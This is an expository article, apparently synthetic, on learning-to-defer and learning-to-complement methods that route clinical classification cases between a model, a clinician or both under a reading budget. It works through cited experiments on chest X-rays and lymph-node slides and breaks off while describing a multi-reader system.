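# Learning to defer and learning to complement in clinical classification under a budget

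## Three ways to handle a case: the model, the clinician or both

Learning to defer and learning to complement are machine-learning methods for dividing diagnostic work between a model and a clinician. They apply to classification, which means assigning each case one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". A system that learns to defer sends each case to either the model or a clinician and treats the answer as final. A system that learns to complement can also combine the answers of both. Clinicians' time is scarce, and a model and a clinician often make mistakes on different cases, so both kinds of system are designed to use clinicians where they improve the result most.

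Suppose a model computes a 12% probability of cancer from a screening mammogram, a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms. If the model decides alone, the system reports "no cancer" and no radiologist opens the image. If the system defers, a radiologist reads the image and the result is the radiologist's answer alone. If it complements, a radiologist reads the image and a formula combines their answer with the model's 12% to produce the result. A learned component, called the gating model or gate, chooses among these options before any radiologist sees the image.

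Many hospitals use a different arrangement, in which the radiologist sees the model's output and then decides. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) call this AI assistance, describe it as by far the most popular arrangement, and distinguish it from delegating a case and from combining two answers. With assistance, the radiologist merges the model's output with their own judgment mentally, whereas complementing uses a formula that designers can inspect and train.

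### Probability, confidence and the basic measures

A classification model gives each possible label a predicted probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Its confidence is the largest of these probabilities. For example, if a model gives "cancer" a probability of 12% and "no cancer" 88%, its confidence is 88%.

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. A calibrated model is right on about 88% of the images for which its confidence is 88%. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration more generally, for a given way of sorting cases into groups. Within each group, the model's predicted probability for a label must equal the share of cases that carry that label. The grouping determines how strict the test is. If all images are in one group, a model that gave every mammogram the average cancer rate would pass, but it would be useless for distinguishing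 between women. If every distinct image forms its own group, only the best possible predictor passes. In practice, researchers mostly group cases by the model's confidence.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can mislead when disease is rare. If 6 of every 1,000 screened women have cancer, a model that calls every mammogram normal is 99.4% accurate but finds no cancers. Medical studies therefore also report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a reader or model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) reported a sensitivity of 93% for a mammogram system that also indicates how reliable its own reading is. At that sensitivity, the system fails to flag 7 of every 100 cancers.

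Coverage measures how cases are divided between the model and clinicians, not how good the answers are. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the percentage of cases that the model classifies alone. At 100% coverage the model decides every case, and at 0% a clinician is involved in every case.

### Chow's reject rule

The idea that a classifier should sometimes withhold its answer is much older than medical AI. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read printed characters, which were often blurred or damaged. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow treated the problem as one of statistical decision theory, assigning a loss to each possible outcome in advance and then minimising the expected loss. Chow also considered a second criterion,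 the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, which resembles today's budgets. In 1970 Chow worked out the general relation between errors and rejections.

The rule follows in a few lines. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a correct answer 0, and a rejection some fixed amount c. If the model's confidence is p, and the probabilities are right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Rejecting costs c. The model should therefore answer when 1 − p is smaller than c, which is the same as

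p > 1 − c,

and abstain otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the case of c = 0.2, where the model needs a confidence above 0.8. With two labels, it answers "cancer" if the probability of cancer is above 80%, "no cancer" if it is below 20%, and nothing in between. The mammogram at 12% gets an answer. The rule does not need the exact probability, only the side of the threshold on which it falls: a confidence of 0.88 and one of 0.96 lead to the same decision. And if a rejection costs more than half as much as an error, a two-label model never abstains, because its confidence cannot drop below 50%.

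Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases rejections. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, give an upper bound on the rejection rate. With a threshold t, the model would have had an error probability of more than 1 − t on every rejected case. Its errors on those cases can't outnumber the errors it would make on all cases with no reject option, so the rejection rate is at most the model's overall error rate divided by 1 − t. A model that is wrong on 7% of all cases, with a threshold of 0.8, can reject at most 35% of them.

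All of this assumes correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that using a separate threshold for each class can do better. The practical danger for a diagnostic system is overconfidence. If a model assigns 90% probability to predictions that are right 75% of the time, it will keep cases that the rule would have rejected at c = 0.2 using the true figure.

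Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two kinds of doubt about a prediction, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the available data do not settle the label, as when a shadow on a chest X-ray fits two diagnoses equally well. More training images will not help there, because the X-ray lacks the information needed to tell the diagnoses apart. Ambiguity can also arise in some regions of the data because the model's mathematical form is too simple for the true pattern, and again more data of the same kind changes little. A case is novel when it differs from everything in the training data, perhaps because a detector is faulty or the patient population has changed. Confidence thresholds suit ambiguity, but to catch novelty designers often put a separate filter in front of the model, which compares each new image with the training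 images and does not use the model's output.

### What deferral adds

Chow's cost c is the same for every case, and his rule doesn't specify what happens to a rejected case. In a hospital, someone has to read it, and that person is better at some cases than others. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes learning to reject, where the system uses a cost fixed in advance, from learning to defer, where the system adapts to the human who takes over.

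Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* and illustrated it with skin cancer. Suppose that a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A reject rule would pass all such cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them than the model, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. For illnesses that the doctor knows well, the system should hand over even cases on which the model is fairly confident.

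The mathematical change is small. The training objective for a rejecting model adds a constant penalty for each case it passes on. Madras and colleagues replaced that constant with the decision-maker's own loss on the case, a numerical penalty for an inaccurate prediction. They proved that the two objectives coincide if the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, so Chow's setting is equivalent to deferring to a hypothetical clinician who is equally good at every case.

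Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the ideal rule for choosing between a model and one clinician when all errors count the same. Write x for the data that the model receives, p(x) for the probability of its most likely label, and q(x) for the probability that this clinician answers correctly on cases like x. The system should defer when

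q(x) ≥ p(x).

Two cases show how this differs from Chow's reject rule with c = 0.2. On a difficult image the model is 70% confident, so Chow's rule rejects it. If the clinician is right on only 60% of such images, deferring raises the chance of an error from 30% to 40%, so the image should stay with the model. On an easier image the model is 92% confident, so Chow's rule keeps it. If the clinician is right on 97% of such images, deferring cuts the chance of an error from 8% to 3%. When several clinicians are available, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that the rule extends to comparing the model with whichever clinician is most likely to be right on the case.

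Deferral still throws away one of the two opinions. Charusaie, Fesharaki and Samadi (2024), in *Defer-and-Fusion*, derived the best predictor for a system that can also build the human answer into its own final prediction, and showed both in theory and in experiments that it strictly improves on deferral. With all three routes open, the ideal rule becomes: for each case, estimate the expected loss of every route given x, and take the route with the lowest. If every error costs 1, the quantities to compare are

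- for the model alone, 1 − p(x)
- for the clinician alone, 1 − q(x)
- for both, the probability that the merged answer is wrong, averaged over the answers that the clinician might give.

The averaging is necessary because the gate acts before the clinician has read the image.

Stating the rule in terms of loss also lets a hospital treat some errors as worse than others. If a missed cancer counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, then for the mammogram at 12%, answering "no cancer" has an expected loss of 0.12 × 20 = 2.4, while recalling the woman for further tests has an expected loss of 0.88. The model's best answer switches to a recall, and the other two routes are better only if their expected loss is below 0.88.

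Merging the model's opinion with the clinician's can be worse than taking the clinician's alone. A perfect merging formula would never do worse on average, since it could give the model no weight whenever the model had nothing to contribute, but actual formulas rest on estimates and simplifying assumptions. Nalisnick and colleagues proved, for one published method, that when the clinician and a very good model see the same data, the formula counts their shared evidence twice and produces an overconfident result.

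A clinician often has an advantage over a model because they know things the image doesn't show, such as the patient's family history or what they found when examining the patient. If a model had extracted everything a mammogram can reveal about cancer, no radiologist who saw only that mammogram could beat it, though real models fall short of this. The gate also lacks the clinician's extra information, so it can only estimate how well the clinician does on average for similar images.

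In an invented example, the model is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of chest X-ray. The clinician is right 95% of the time for the half of patients whose history is revealing and 60% of the time for the other half. The clinician's average is 77.5%, so the gate leaves all these X-rays to the model, with an error rate of 20%. A gate that could identify the patients with a revealing history would defer those cases and leave the rest to the model. If the model does equally well in both halves, the error rate would fall to 12.5%, an improvement that no amount of training on images can provide.

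The gate needs only a partial picture of the clinician. Nalisnick and colleagues show that it has to be accurate enough to identify the cases that the clinician is more likely than the model to get right, and that this gets harder as the clinician's expertise becomes more fine-grained. A gate that captured everything the clinician knows could make the diagnosis itself, without consulting the clinician.

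### A thousand images

A made-up workload illustrates the ideal rule. A department has 1,000 images in three groups, and the gate can recognise the group from the image. Group A contains the routine images, group B harder ones, and group C a small set on which the model performs poorly. Each cell gives the error rate, with the expected number of errors in brackets.

| Group | Images | Model alone | Clinician alone | Combined | Best route |
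|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 2% (12) | 3% (18) | 1.5% (9) | combine |
| B | 300 | 10% (30) | 6% (18) | 5% (15) | combine |
| C | 100 | 30% (30) | 10% (10) | 14% (14) | defer |
| All | 1,000 | 72 | 46 | 38 | 34 |

The model alone makes 72 errors and the clinician alone makes 46. Combining their answers on every image reduces the total to 38. The ideal rule instead defers to the clinician on group C, where the model is wrong so often that combining the two answers is less accurate than using the clinician's alone. This avoids four errors, for a total of 9 + 15 + 10 = 34, fewer than half of the model's.

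To get there, however, the clinician reads all 1,000 images, so coverage is zero and the department saves no reading time. Group A accounts for 600 of those images, and involving the clinician in them prevents three errors, or one for every 200 readings. The rule allows this because it counts errors but not the clinician's time. Zhang and colleagues argue that a trained gate without a constraint will also almost never select the model alone, since human experts usually outperform the model.

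One remedy is to add a penalty for each reading. In this example, any penalty above 0.005 errors per reading would return group A to the model. But someone has to set the penalty in advance, which Punzi and colleagues consider a major drawback of this approach. A department is more likely to know how many images its radiologists can read in a week. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) therefore limits the share of cases that the system may defer, because the human's time is limited. If the radiologists can read only a few hundred of the 1,000 images, the routing with 34 errors is not feasible, and the system needs a budget that limits how many cases the gate may send them.

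## Chest X-rays: training a model that can defer

A gate has to learn which cases to defer before anyone can limit how many it defers. The ideal rule compares the probability that the model is right with the probability that the clinician is right. A hospital knows neither probability, but it has past cases, each with an image, a correct label and a clinician's answer. A training method has to produce a model and a gate from these cases.

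Madras and colleagues trained the two together. For each case, their network outputs a diagnosis and a probability of deferring, π. Training minimises the sum over all cases of

(1 − π) × (model's loss) + π × (clinician's loss + γ),

where γ is an optional penalty for deferring. Where the clinician's loss plus the penalty is lower than the model's loss, training raises π. One test used patient records from the Heritage Health dataset and a simulated decision-maker, a second network that also received each patient's main condition. It was wrong on 16% of cases, against 21% for the model. In one version the researchers made it unreliable for men by flipping its answers with a probability of 30%. The trained gate then deferred women's cases more readily than men's.

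This loss covered only two labels, and it needed a probability from the clinician, whereas many datasets record just the final answer. The researchers also blocked the gate's training signal from reaching the classifier, so the classifier trained as though it would handle every case and could not specialise in those the clinician finds hard. Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss to more than two labels and proved that minimising it need not produce the ideal rule. They also tried it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert that recognised some kinds perfectly and guessed on the rest. Even when the expert was perfect on seven of the ten kinds, the network almost never deferred. It had fitted the training photographs so closely that its own loss approached zero, and the expert no longer looked better than the network on any of them.

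### "Defer" as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag defined a loss for the whole system. If the model answers, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If the system defers, the clinician's answer is scored the same way, plus an optional penalty c for consulting them. The system loss is the average over all cases. Training cannot minimise it directly, because a tiny change to the network usually changes no answers and so doesn't show which direction is better. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

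To build one, Mozannar and Sontag treated deferral as one more answer that the network can give. Take an X-ray that shows a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. The network has three possible actions, and each has a cost:

- "effusion" costs 0
- "no effusion" costs 1
- "defer" costs c if the radiologist is right and 1 + c if the radiologist is wrong.

Cost-sensitive learning trains a model to pick the lowest-cost action when costs differ from case to case. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss for it weights each action by the highest cost on that case minus the action's own cost, so the lowest-cost action has the largest weight.

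The network computes a score for each action. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the system takes the action with the largest share. The surrogate loss on a case is the sum, over all actions, of −weight × ln(share). If c is zero, this reduces to

−ln s(correct label) − [radiologist right] × ln s(defer),

where s is the share and the bracket equals 1 if the radiologist is right and 0 otherwise. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, the usual objective for training classifiers, and it falls as the correct label's share rises. The second term falls as the share of "defer" rises, but it applies only to images that the radiologist reads correctly.

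Suppose the network's current shares for the X-ray are 50% for "effusion", 20% for "no effusion" and 30% for "defer". The lower half of the table shows how strongly one training step pushes each score up or down.

| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First term, −ln 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Second term, −ln 0.3 | 1.204 | absent |
| Surrogate loss | 1.897 | 0.693 |
| Push on "effusion" | 0 | +0.5 |
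| Push on "no effusion" | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Push on "defer" | +0.4 | −0.3 |

Only the gradients of the loss affect training, so it doesn't matter that the loss is higher when the radiologist is right. A correct reading raises the score for deferring, while a wrong one lowers it and strengthens the model's own answer.

### What consistency guarantees

Over many X-rays that look alike to the network, these pushes balance out. Suppose 70% of such X-rays show an effusion and the radiologist reads 80% of them correctly. The average weights are then 0.7 for "effusion", 0.3 for "no effusion" and 0.8 for "defer". The surrogate is lowest when the shares are proportional to the weights, so dividing each weight by their total of 1.8 gives shares of 39%, 17% and 44%. "Defer" has the largest share, as the ideal rule requires, since 80% is more than 70%. If the radiologist were right on only 60%, "effusion"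 would have the largest share and the model would answer.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that, in general, minimising the surrogate over all possible functions on the true distribution of cases yields the ideal rule. Statisticians call this property consistency. The result applies to a network that is flexible enough to represent any pattern and is trained on unlimited data.

The guarantee does not extend to a network that is too simple for the task. Mozannar and Sontag illustrated this with two groups of patients and a model that can only separate labels with a straight boundary. The clinician is perfect on the larger group, whose labels no straight boundary can separate, so the model should learn the smaller group and ignore the larger one. But the surrogate's first term covers every case, so training still penalises the model for errors on patients who should go to the clinician. The researchers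 therefore added a factor α that multiplies the first term whenever the clinician is right. In 200 simulated trials with linear models, the surrogate with α at 0 was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a simpler method, confidence comparison. With α at 0.5 or 1, it only matched that method. The surrogate is consistent only at α = 1, so the most accurate version in these trials lacked the guarantee.

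Consistency also doesn't guarantee good performance on a small dataset. Confidence comparison, which is consistent too, trains one network to make the diagnosis and another to predict whether the clinician will be right, then defers if the second network's confidence is higher. With 2,000 training photographs from CIFAR-10, it reached 62% accuracy, while the surrogate reached 70%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the gap partly to training two networks instead of one.

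### The CheXpert experiment

The medical test used CheXpert, which contains more than 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Software had labelled the images by extracting findings from the radiologists' reports. Mozannar and Sontag used five findings: collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), consolidation, fluid in the lungs (edema) and pleural effusion. They treated each as a separate yes-or-no task with its own deferral decision. They used 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, with no patient in more than one part.

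The researchers used a simulated radiologist instead of a real one, and its accuracy depended on whether the X-ray showed a support device. Without a device, the simulated radiologist had a 50% or 70% chance of being right, depending on the version. With a device, the chance ranged from 70% to 100%. The researchers reasoned that a patient with a device may have a medical history that a real radiologist would know.

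Mozannar and Sontag trained the network as an ordinary classifier for three passes through the data, then with the surrogate for a fourth. They tuned α on the validation images. They compared their method with confidence comparison and with a simple threshold on the model's confidence. They measured the whole system by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that an X-ray with the finding ranks above one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

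The researchers simulated a radiologist who was right on 70% of X-rays without a device and on all those with one. With this radiologist, the surrogate's best AUROC was about 0.02 to 0.04 higher than that of confidence comparison, depending on the finding. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the advantage ranged from 0.007 for consolidation to 0.027 for cardiomegaly. Confidence comparison beat the simple threshold. When the researchers hid the left part of every X-ray from the network, all the methods did worse, but the surrogate still did best.

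Mozannar and Sontag report that the surrogate's advantage grows as the radiologist's accuracy becomes more uneven. Their results support this for the best AUROC but less clearly for the average. When the simulated radiologist had a 70% chance of being right on every image, and so had no particular strengths for the model to learn, the average advantage on cardiomegaly was still 0.024, close to the 0.027 above. Much of the average gain on cardiomegaly therefore probably came from training a better model, not from learning when the radiologist does well.

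The simulation also favoured deferral. A support device is visible in the image, so the gate could predict from the image alone when the radiologist was reliable. Apart from the effect of devices, the simulated radiologist was as likely to miss an obvious effusion as a faint one, whereas real readers and models tend to struggle with some of the same images.

*Who Should Predict?* later compared deferral methods on about 4,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, with readings by real people. Here the differences were small. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate was 90.8% accurate, confidence comparison 90.5% and the best method 91.3%. For pneumothorax, air around the lung, the surrogate came last with 96.3%, and four other methods tied at 97.8%. The correct label was a consensus of several readers, and the "clinician" was one of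 them picked at random, which probably overstates the clinician's accuracy.

Deciding separately on each finding also creates practical problems. If the system defers 20% of X-rays on each of five findings, a radiologist may have to open anything from 20% to 100% of the images, depending on how much the deferrals overlap. The decisions can also contradict one another, for example if the model reports consolidation but defers the broader question of whether the lung is cloudy at all. In *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Learning to Defer for Medical Imaging*, Strong, Saha and colleagues (2026) found such contradictions when a system decided finding by finding, and removed them by restricting the system to consistent combinations of decisions.

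### Estimating how often the clinician is right

A hospital might want the gate to estimate the probability q that the radiologist is right, as well as decide whether to defer. In theory the surrogate provides this estimate, because at the optimum the share of "defer" is q/(1 + q), and dividing that share by one minus itself gives q. In the example above, 0.444/0.556 gives 0.8.

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) showed that this formula fails in practice. It gives a valid probability only if the share of "defer" is at most 50%, and softmax doesn't enforce that limit. A share of 60% implies that the radiologist is right 150% of the time. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with a simulated expert, 39.4% of the test images produced estimates above 100%. Even after the researchers capped these at 100%, the estimates differed from the expert's actual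 accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average.

The remedy is a one-vs-all loss, which gives each label, and deferral, its own yes-or-no output, so that the estimate of the expert's accuracy always lies between 0 and 100%. This loss is also consistent, and it reduced the average error in that estimate to 3.0 points. On HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions, its estimates of a simulated expert's errors were again much closer to the truth, and the whole system was no less accurate. The softmax version can still send cases to the right place, because that depends only on which share is largest, but its faulty percentages do harm when someone uses them to measure risk.

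### Models too simple for the ideal rule

*Who Should Predict?* returned to the problem of simple models, using artificial data for which some linear model and linear gate together make no errors. Training with Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate reached an accuracy of only 89.1%, and the one-vs-all loss 91.8%. The effusion example shows why. When the radiologist is right, "effusion" and "defer" compete for shares that add up to one. The best compromise is 50% each, which still leaves a loss of 1.386. So the network incurs a loss for not fitting the label even on images that it should simply defer. The paper proposes

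−2 ln( s(correct label) + [radiologist right] × s(defer) )

instead. If the radiologist is right, this falls to zero when either action takes the whole share, or when the two split it in any proportion. The network can then leave difficult images to the radiologist and devote its limited capacity to the others.

The new loss reached 97.9% on the artificial data. A version of Madras and colleagues' loss reached 99.2% there but did worse than the new loss on nearly all the other datasets. The researchers could not establish whether their loss is consistent in Mozannar and Sontag's sense. A model trained with it may also do badly on the images it leaves to the radiologist, which matters when no radiologist is available. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a good linear pair, even when a perfect one exists, unless a widely held conjecture in computer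 science is false. An exact search is feasible for small datasets. On 1,000 noisy examples, where the lowest possible error rate was 7.5%, the search had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new loss and 21.4% for the best earlier method.

### Underfitting and the case against an extra class

So far c has been zero. A positive cost creates a different problem by making training slightly reward wrong labels when the radiologist errs. If c is 0.1 and the radiologist misreads the X-ray with the effusion, the costs are 0 for "effusion", 1 for "no effusion" and 1.1 for "defer", so the weights are 1.1, 0.1 and 0. With two labels this hardly matters, because the correct one still has 92% of the total weight. With 100 labels, each of the 99 wrong ones gets a weight of 0.1, and the correct label's share drops to 10%.

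As a result, the model underfits, meaning it fails to learn patterns that are present in the data. *Post-Hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan et al., 2022) identified the problem and proposed training the model first and adding the gate afterwards. This approach also suits finished models that a hospital may not retrain.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that having several clinicians can cause underfitting even if c is zero. Each clinician adds another "defer" action, and all the actions divide the same total. With one radiologist who is right 80% of the time, the ideal shares for "effusion" and "no effusion" were 39% and 17%. With three such radiologists, they shrink to 21% and 9%. The order is still correct, but the gap has almost halved, so a smaller estimation error can reverse the order. In a test on everyday photographs, adding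 simulated experts on different dog breeds made the system less accurate, although the experts collectively knew more. Liu and colleagues propose rewarding only the highest-scoring correct expert in each case.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* argues that the mistake is adding the extra class. The label probabilities must add up to one because exactly one label is correct, but the clinicians' chances of being right need not, since all of them may be right at once. Forcing labels and clinicians to share a single total of one distorts training. If six of eight clinicians read an image correctly, the original surrogate gives that image seven times the influence it would have in ordinary training, and such images tend to be easy. Liu and colleagues' solution removes this effect but lowers the scores of every other clinician who was right, so a rare specialist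 may never be chosen.

The paper's alternative uses softmax for the labels only and a separate yes-or-no output for each clinician. On CIFAR-10 with 32 largely redundant simulated experts, it reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for the model alone and 85.9% for Liu and colleagues' method. None of the tests used medical data. The case for this method is also weaker for a hospital with one radiologist per image, where an image can have at most twice its ordinary influence.

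Like confidence comparison, the alternative estimates the model's and each clinician's chance of being right separately, then picks the one with the highest chance. Its label scores are trained without information about where the clinician is strong, so it loses the specialisation that Mozannar and Sontag wanted from joint training. This loss is largest for simple models, which cannot learn every kind of case. *Who Should Predict?* recommends trying confidence comparison first.

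### A price for each deferral

With a penalty of c for each deferral, the ideal system defers only when the clinician's probability of being right exceeds the model's by at least c. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) derives the corresponding rule for a gate added to a fixed model. The penalty sets the minimum expected gain in accuracy that justifies a clinician's reading, but the number of readings depends on which images arrive.

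In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the clinician's error rate was 4 percentage points below the model's on 300 images, 20 points below it on 100, and slightly above it on the remaining 600. If the system can only defer or let the model answer, it sends 400 images to the clinician at any deferral penalty below 0.04, 100 at a penalty between 0.04 and 0.20, and none at a higher one. Because the gate treats all the images in a group alike, a department with time for 250 readings can't find a penalty that defers exactly 250 images.

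## Lymph-node slides: combining the clinician's answer with the model's

Deferral discards the model's prediction as soon as a clinician answers, even when both contain useful evidence. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) describes a system that can use both. For each case, the system estimates whether a human answer is worth its cost. If it requests one, it bases the final prediction on both the case data and the answer. In the medical experiment, the task was to detect metastasis (cancer that had spread) in microscope slides of lymph nodes from women with a history of breast cancer.

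The value of a clinician's answer depends on how it would change the result, so we need to know how it will be combined with the model's answer before deciding whether to ask for it.

### Merging two answers with Bayes' rule

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) summarises the human reader in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the reader gives each answer for each true label. With two labels, sensitivity and specificity determine the whole table.

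Suppose the model gives a slide a 30% probability of cancer, and a pathologist with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity then says "cancer". Among 1,000 slides that the model rates at 30%, 300 have cancer, and the pathologist flags 270 of them. The other 700 are free of cancer, and the pathologist wrongly flags 35. So 270 of the 305 flagged slides have cancer:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.270 / 0.305 ≈ 89%.

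If the pathologist had said "no cancer", the probability would have dropped to about 4%. With more labels, the formula still multiplies the model's probability for each label by how often the reader gives this answer when that label is true, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

The model's probabilities have to be calibrated for this to work. If an overconfident model had given the same slide 3% instead of 30%, the merged probability would be 36%, and the system would override the pathologist's answer. Kerrigan and colleagues found that the combination's accuracy approaches that of the model alone as the model becomes more overconfident, and that of the human as it becomes underconfident.

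They tested the formula on everyday photographs labelled by online workers. On CIFAR-10H, which adds human labels to the CIFAR-10 test photographs, the error rate was 6.1% for one model, 4.6% for the humans and 2.9% for the combination. On ImageNet-16H, which uses deliberately distorted photographs, the rates were 11.1%, 10.0% and 6.6%. Ten labelled photographs were enough to fit a combination that beat both the model and the human, because the method starts by assuming that the human is about as accurate as the model and then adjusts. A version that used only the model's labels, without its probabilities, did not produce an effective combination on CIFAR-10H.

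### When the model and the clinician share errors

The formula assumes that, given the true label, the clinician's answer does not depend on the model's output. In the example, this means that the pathologist wrongly flags 5% of cancer-free slides whether the model rates them at 1% or at 30%. That is doubtful, because the cancer-free slides that the model rates at 30% probably include harmless tissue that resembles cancer, which can mislead a pathologist too. If the pathologist wrongly flags 30% of these slides, the true probability of cancer after a "cancer" reading is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.21), or 56%, rather than the 89% that the formula gives.

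Kerrigan and colleagues accept that the assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, but found only weak dependence in their two sets of photographs. That is limited evidence that the dependence is also weak when pathologists read slides. Nalisnick and colleagues also proved that this formula gives overconfident probabilities when a very good model and the clinician see the same data. In the extreme case, where the model's 30% already reflects everything in the slide and the pathologist sees only the slide, the probability should stay at 30% whatever the pathologist says.

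Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, using simulated clinicians. When the clinician knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated model gave the best combination. When the clinician was a copy of the image model, and so added no information, the worst-calibrated model gave the most accurate combination. On ImageNet-16H, which has real human labels, the best-calibrated model never gave the best combination. Kerrigan and colleagues had found that calibration generally helps. Both results can hold if the best setting is near perfect calibration but not exactly at it.

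A system can avoid the independence assumption by learning the merged prediction directly from past cases that include the data, the human's answer and the correct answer. Kerrigan and colleagues tried a more flexible formula of this kind, which sometimes had slightly lower error rates but needed far more labelled examples.

### Deciding whether to buy an answer

Wilder and colleagues took the direct route. Their main system contains three calibrated networks, which estimate

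- the probability of cancer given the slide
- the probability of each human answer given the slide
- the probability of cancer given the slide and the human answer.

The system uses the second network to predict what the pathologist might say, and the third to find the best final answer for each possible reply. Averaging over these replies gives the expected benefit of consulting the pathologist. The system does so if this benefit, minus the cost c of a reading, exceeds the expected benefit of answering alone. Decision theorists call the increase in expected benefit from the pathologist's reply its value of information.

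If the model gives a 30% probability of cancer, the system would be right 70% of the time by answering "no cancer" on its own. With a reading from the pathologist in the example, it would be right 93.5% of the time. A reading is therefore worth requesting if the penalty for requesting it is below 0.235 errors.

If the model gives 2%, however, even a reading of "cancer" raises the probability only to 27%. "No cancer" is still the more likely label, so the reading can't change the answer and has no value. For this pathologist, a reading has value only if the model's probability is between about 5% and 90%. But if a missed cancer counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, a reading has value even at 2%. Answering "no cancer" without one then has an expected loss of 0.40, and buying one reduces the loss to 0.09.

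Wilder and colleagues also built a simpler version that learns whether to ask the human without estimating these probabilities. It performed better when it adopted the human's answer than when it used a separate merging network, so this version defers to the human instead of combining the two answers.

### Training the model for the team

The usual approach is to train each network separately and then add the rule for asking. Wilder and colleagues compared this with joint training, which adjusts all the networks to improve the final result. During joint training, the decision to ask is a number q between 0 and 1, and the loss on each case is

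loss(q × merged prediction + (1 − q) × model's own prediction) + c × q.

Suppose the merged prediction gives the correct label a probability of 90% and the model alone gives it 30%. On a slide that the model will probably decide alone (q = 0.1), raising the model's figure to 60% cuts the logarithmic loss by 0.56. On a slide that will probably go to a pathologist (q = 0.9), the same improvement cuts the loss by only 0.035, about one-sixteenth as much. Training therefore makes a model with limited capacity better at the first kind of slide and may make it worse at the second.

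The lymph-node test used 127 slides from CAMELYON16, a public competition. A pathologist with unlimited time had supplied the correct labels. A panel of pathologists had also read the slides under realistic time pressure and made errors, and the researchers drew the human answers from these readings. They used another 270 slides, which the panel had not read, for pretraining. An image network estimated the probability of cancer in small patches of each slide, producing a heat map. The system's inputs were measurements from this map, such as the size of the largest suspicious region.

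The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss, which adds the cost of readings to the classification errors. Each cell gives the average over reading costs from 0 to 0.2, with the range in brackets. Negative numbers mean that joint training did worse.

| Network | All errors count equally | Missed cancers count double |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 4.5% (−3.1 to 10.4) | 5.1% (−1.3 to 15.2) |
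| Two layers, 20 units | 1.8% (0.3 to 2.7) | 1.9% (−0.8 to 4.9) |
| Two layers, 50 units | 0.03% (0 to 2.3) | 1.7% (−0.7 to 2.3) |

Joint training helped small networks most. With so few slides, not all of these differences were statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for the simpler, deferring version, where joint training cut the loss by up to 20% and the differences were significant.

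Wilder and colleagues then found that over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group with only 10% of the slides. In this group, the separately trained model had an error rate of 29%, and the jointly trained model made no errors. The jointly trained model did worse in another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect. Overall, the loss fell by about 2%. The pattern fits the theory, but the first group contains only about 13 of the 127 slides, so the improvement from 29% to zero amounts to roughly four slides.

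A larger test, on 14,000 galaxy images that volunteers had sorted into five classes, shows the trade-off more clearly. For one class, the jointly trained model had a higher error rate than the separately trained model without human input, but a lower one with it. The joint system used slightly more human answers for this class, but the researchers judged the increase too small to explain the improvement.

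Specialising the model is risky in a hospital because its weak spots are safe only while the pathologists on duty have the same strengths as those in the training data. Also, none of the pathologists worked with the system, which used answers they had already given, so the test doesn't show how they would read a stream made up mostly of difficult slides.

### Choosing how many readers to ask

Hospitals sometimes ask a second or third reader about a difficult case. *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) presents LECODU, a system that chooses how many readers to consult and whether to use the model's answer. With three readers available, the gate has seven options: the model alone, the model with one, two or three readers, or one, two or three readers without the model. A small network then computes the final label from the selected answers,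 with zeros in place of the unselected ones.

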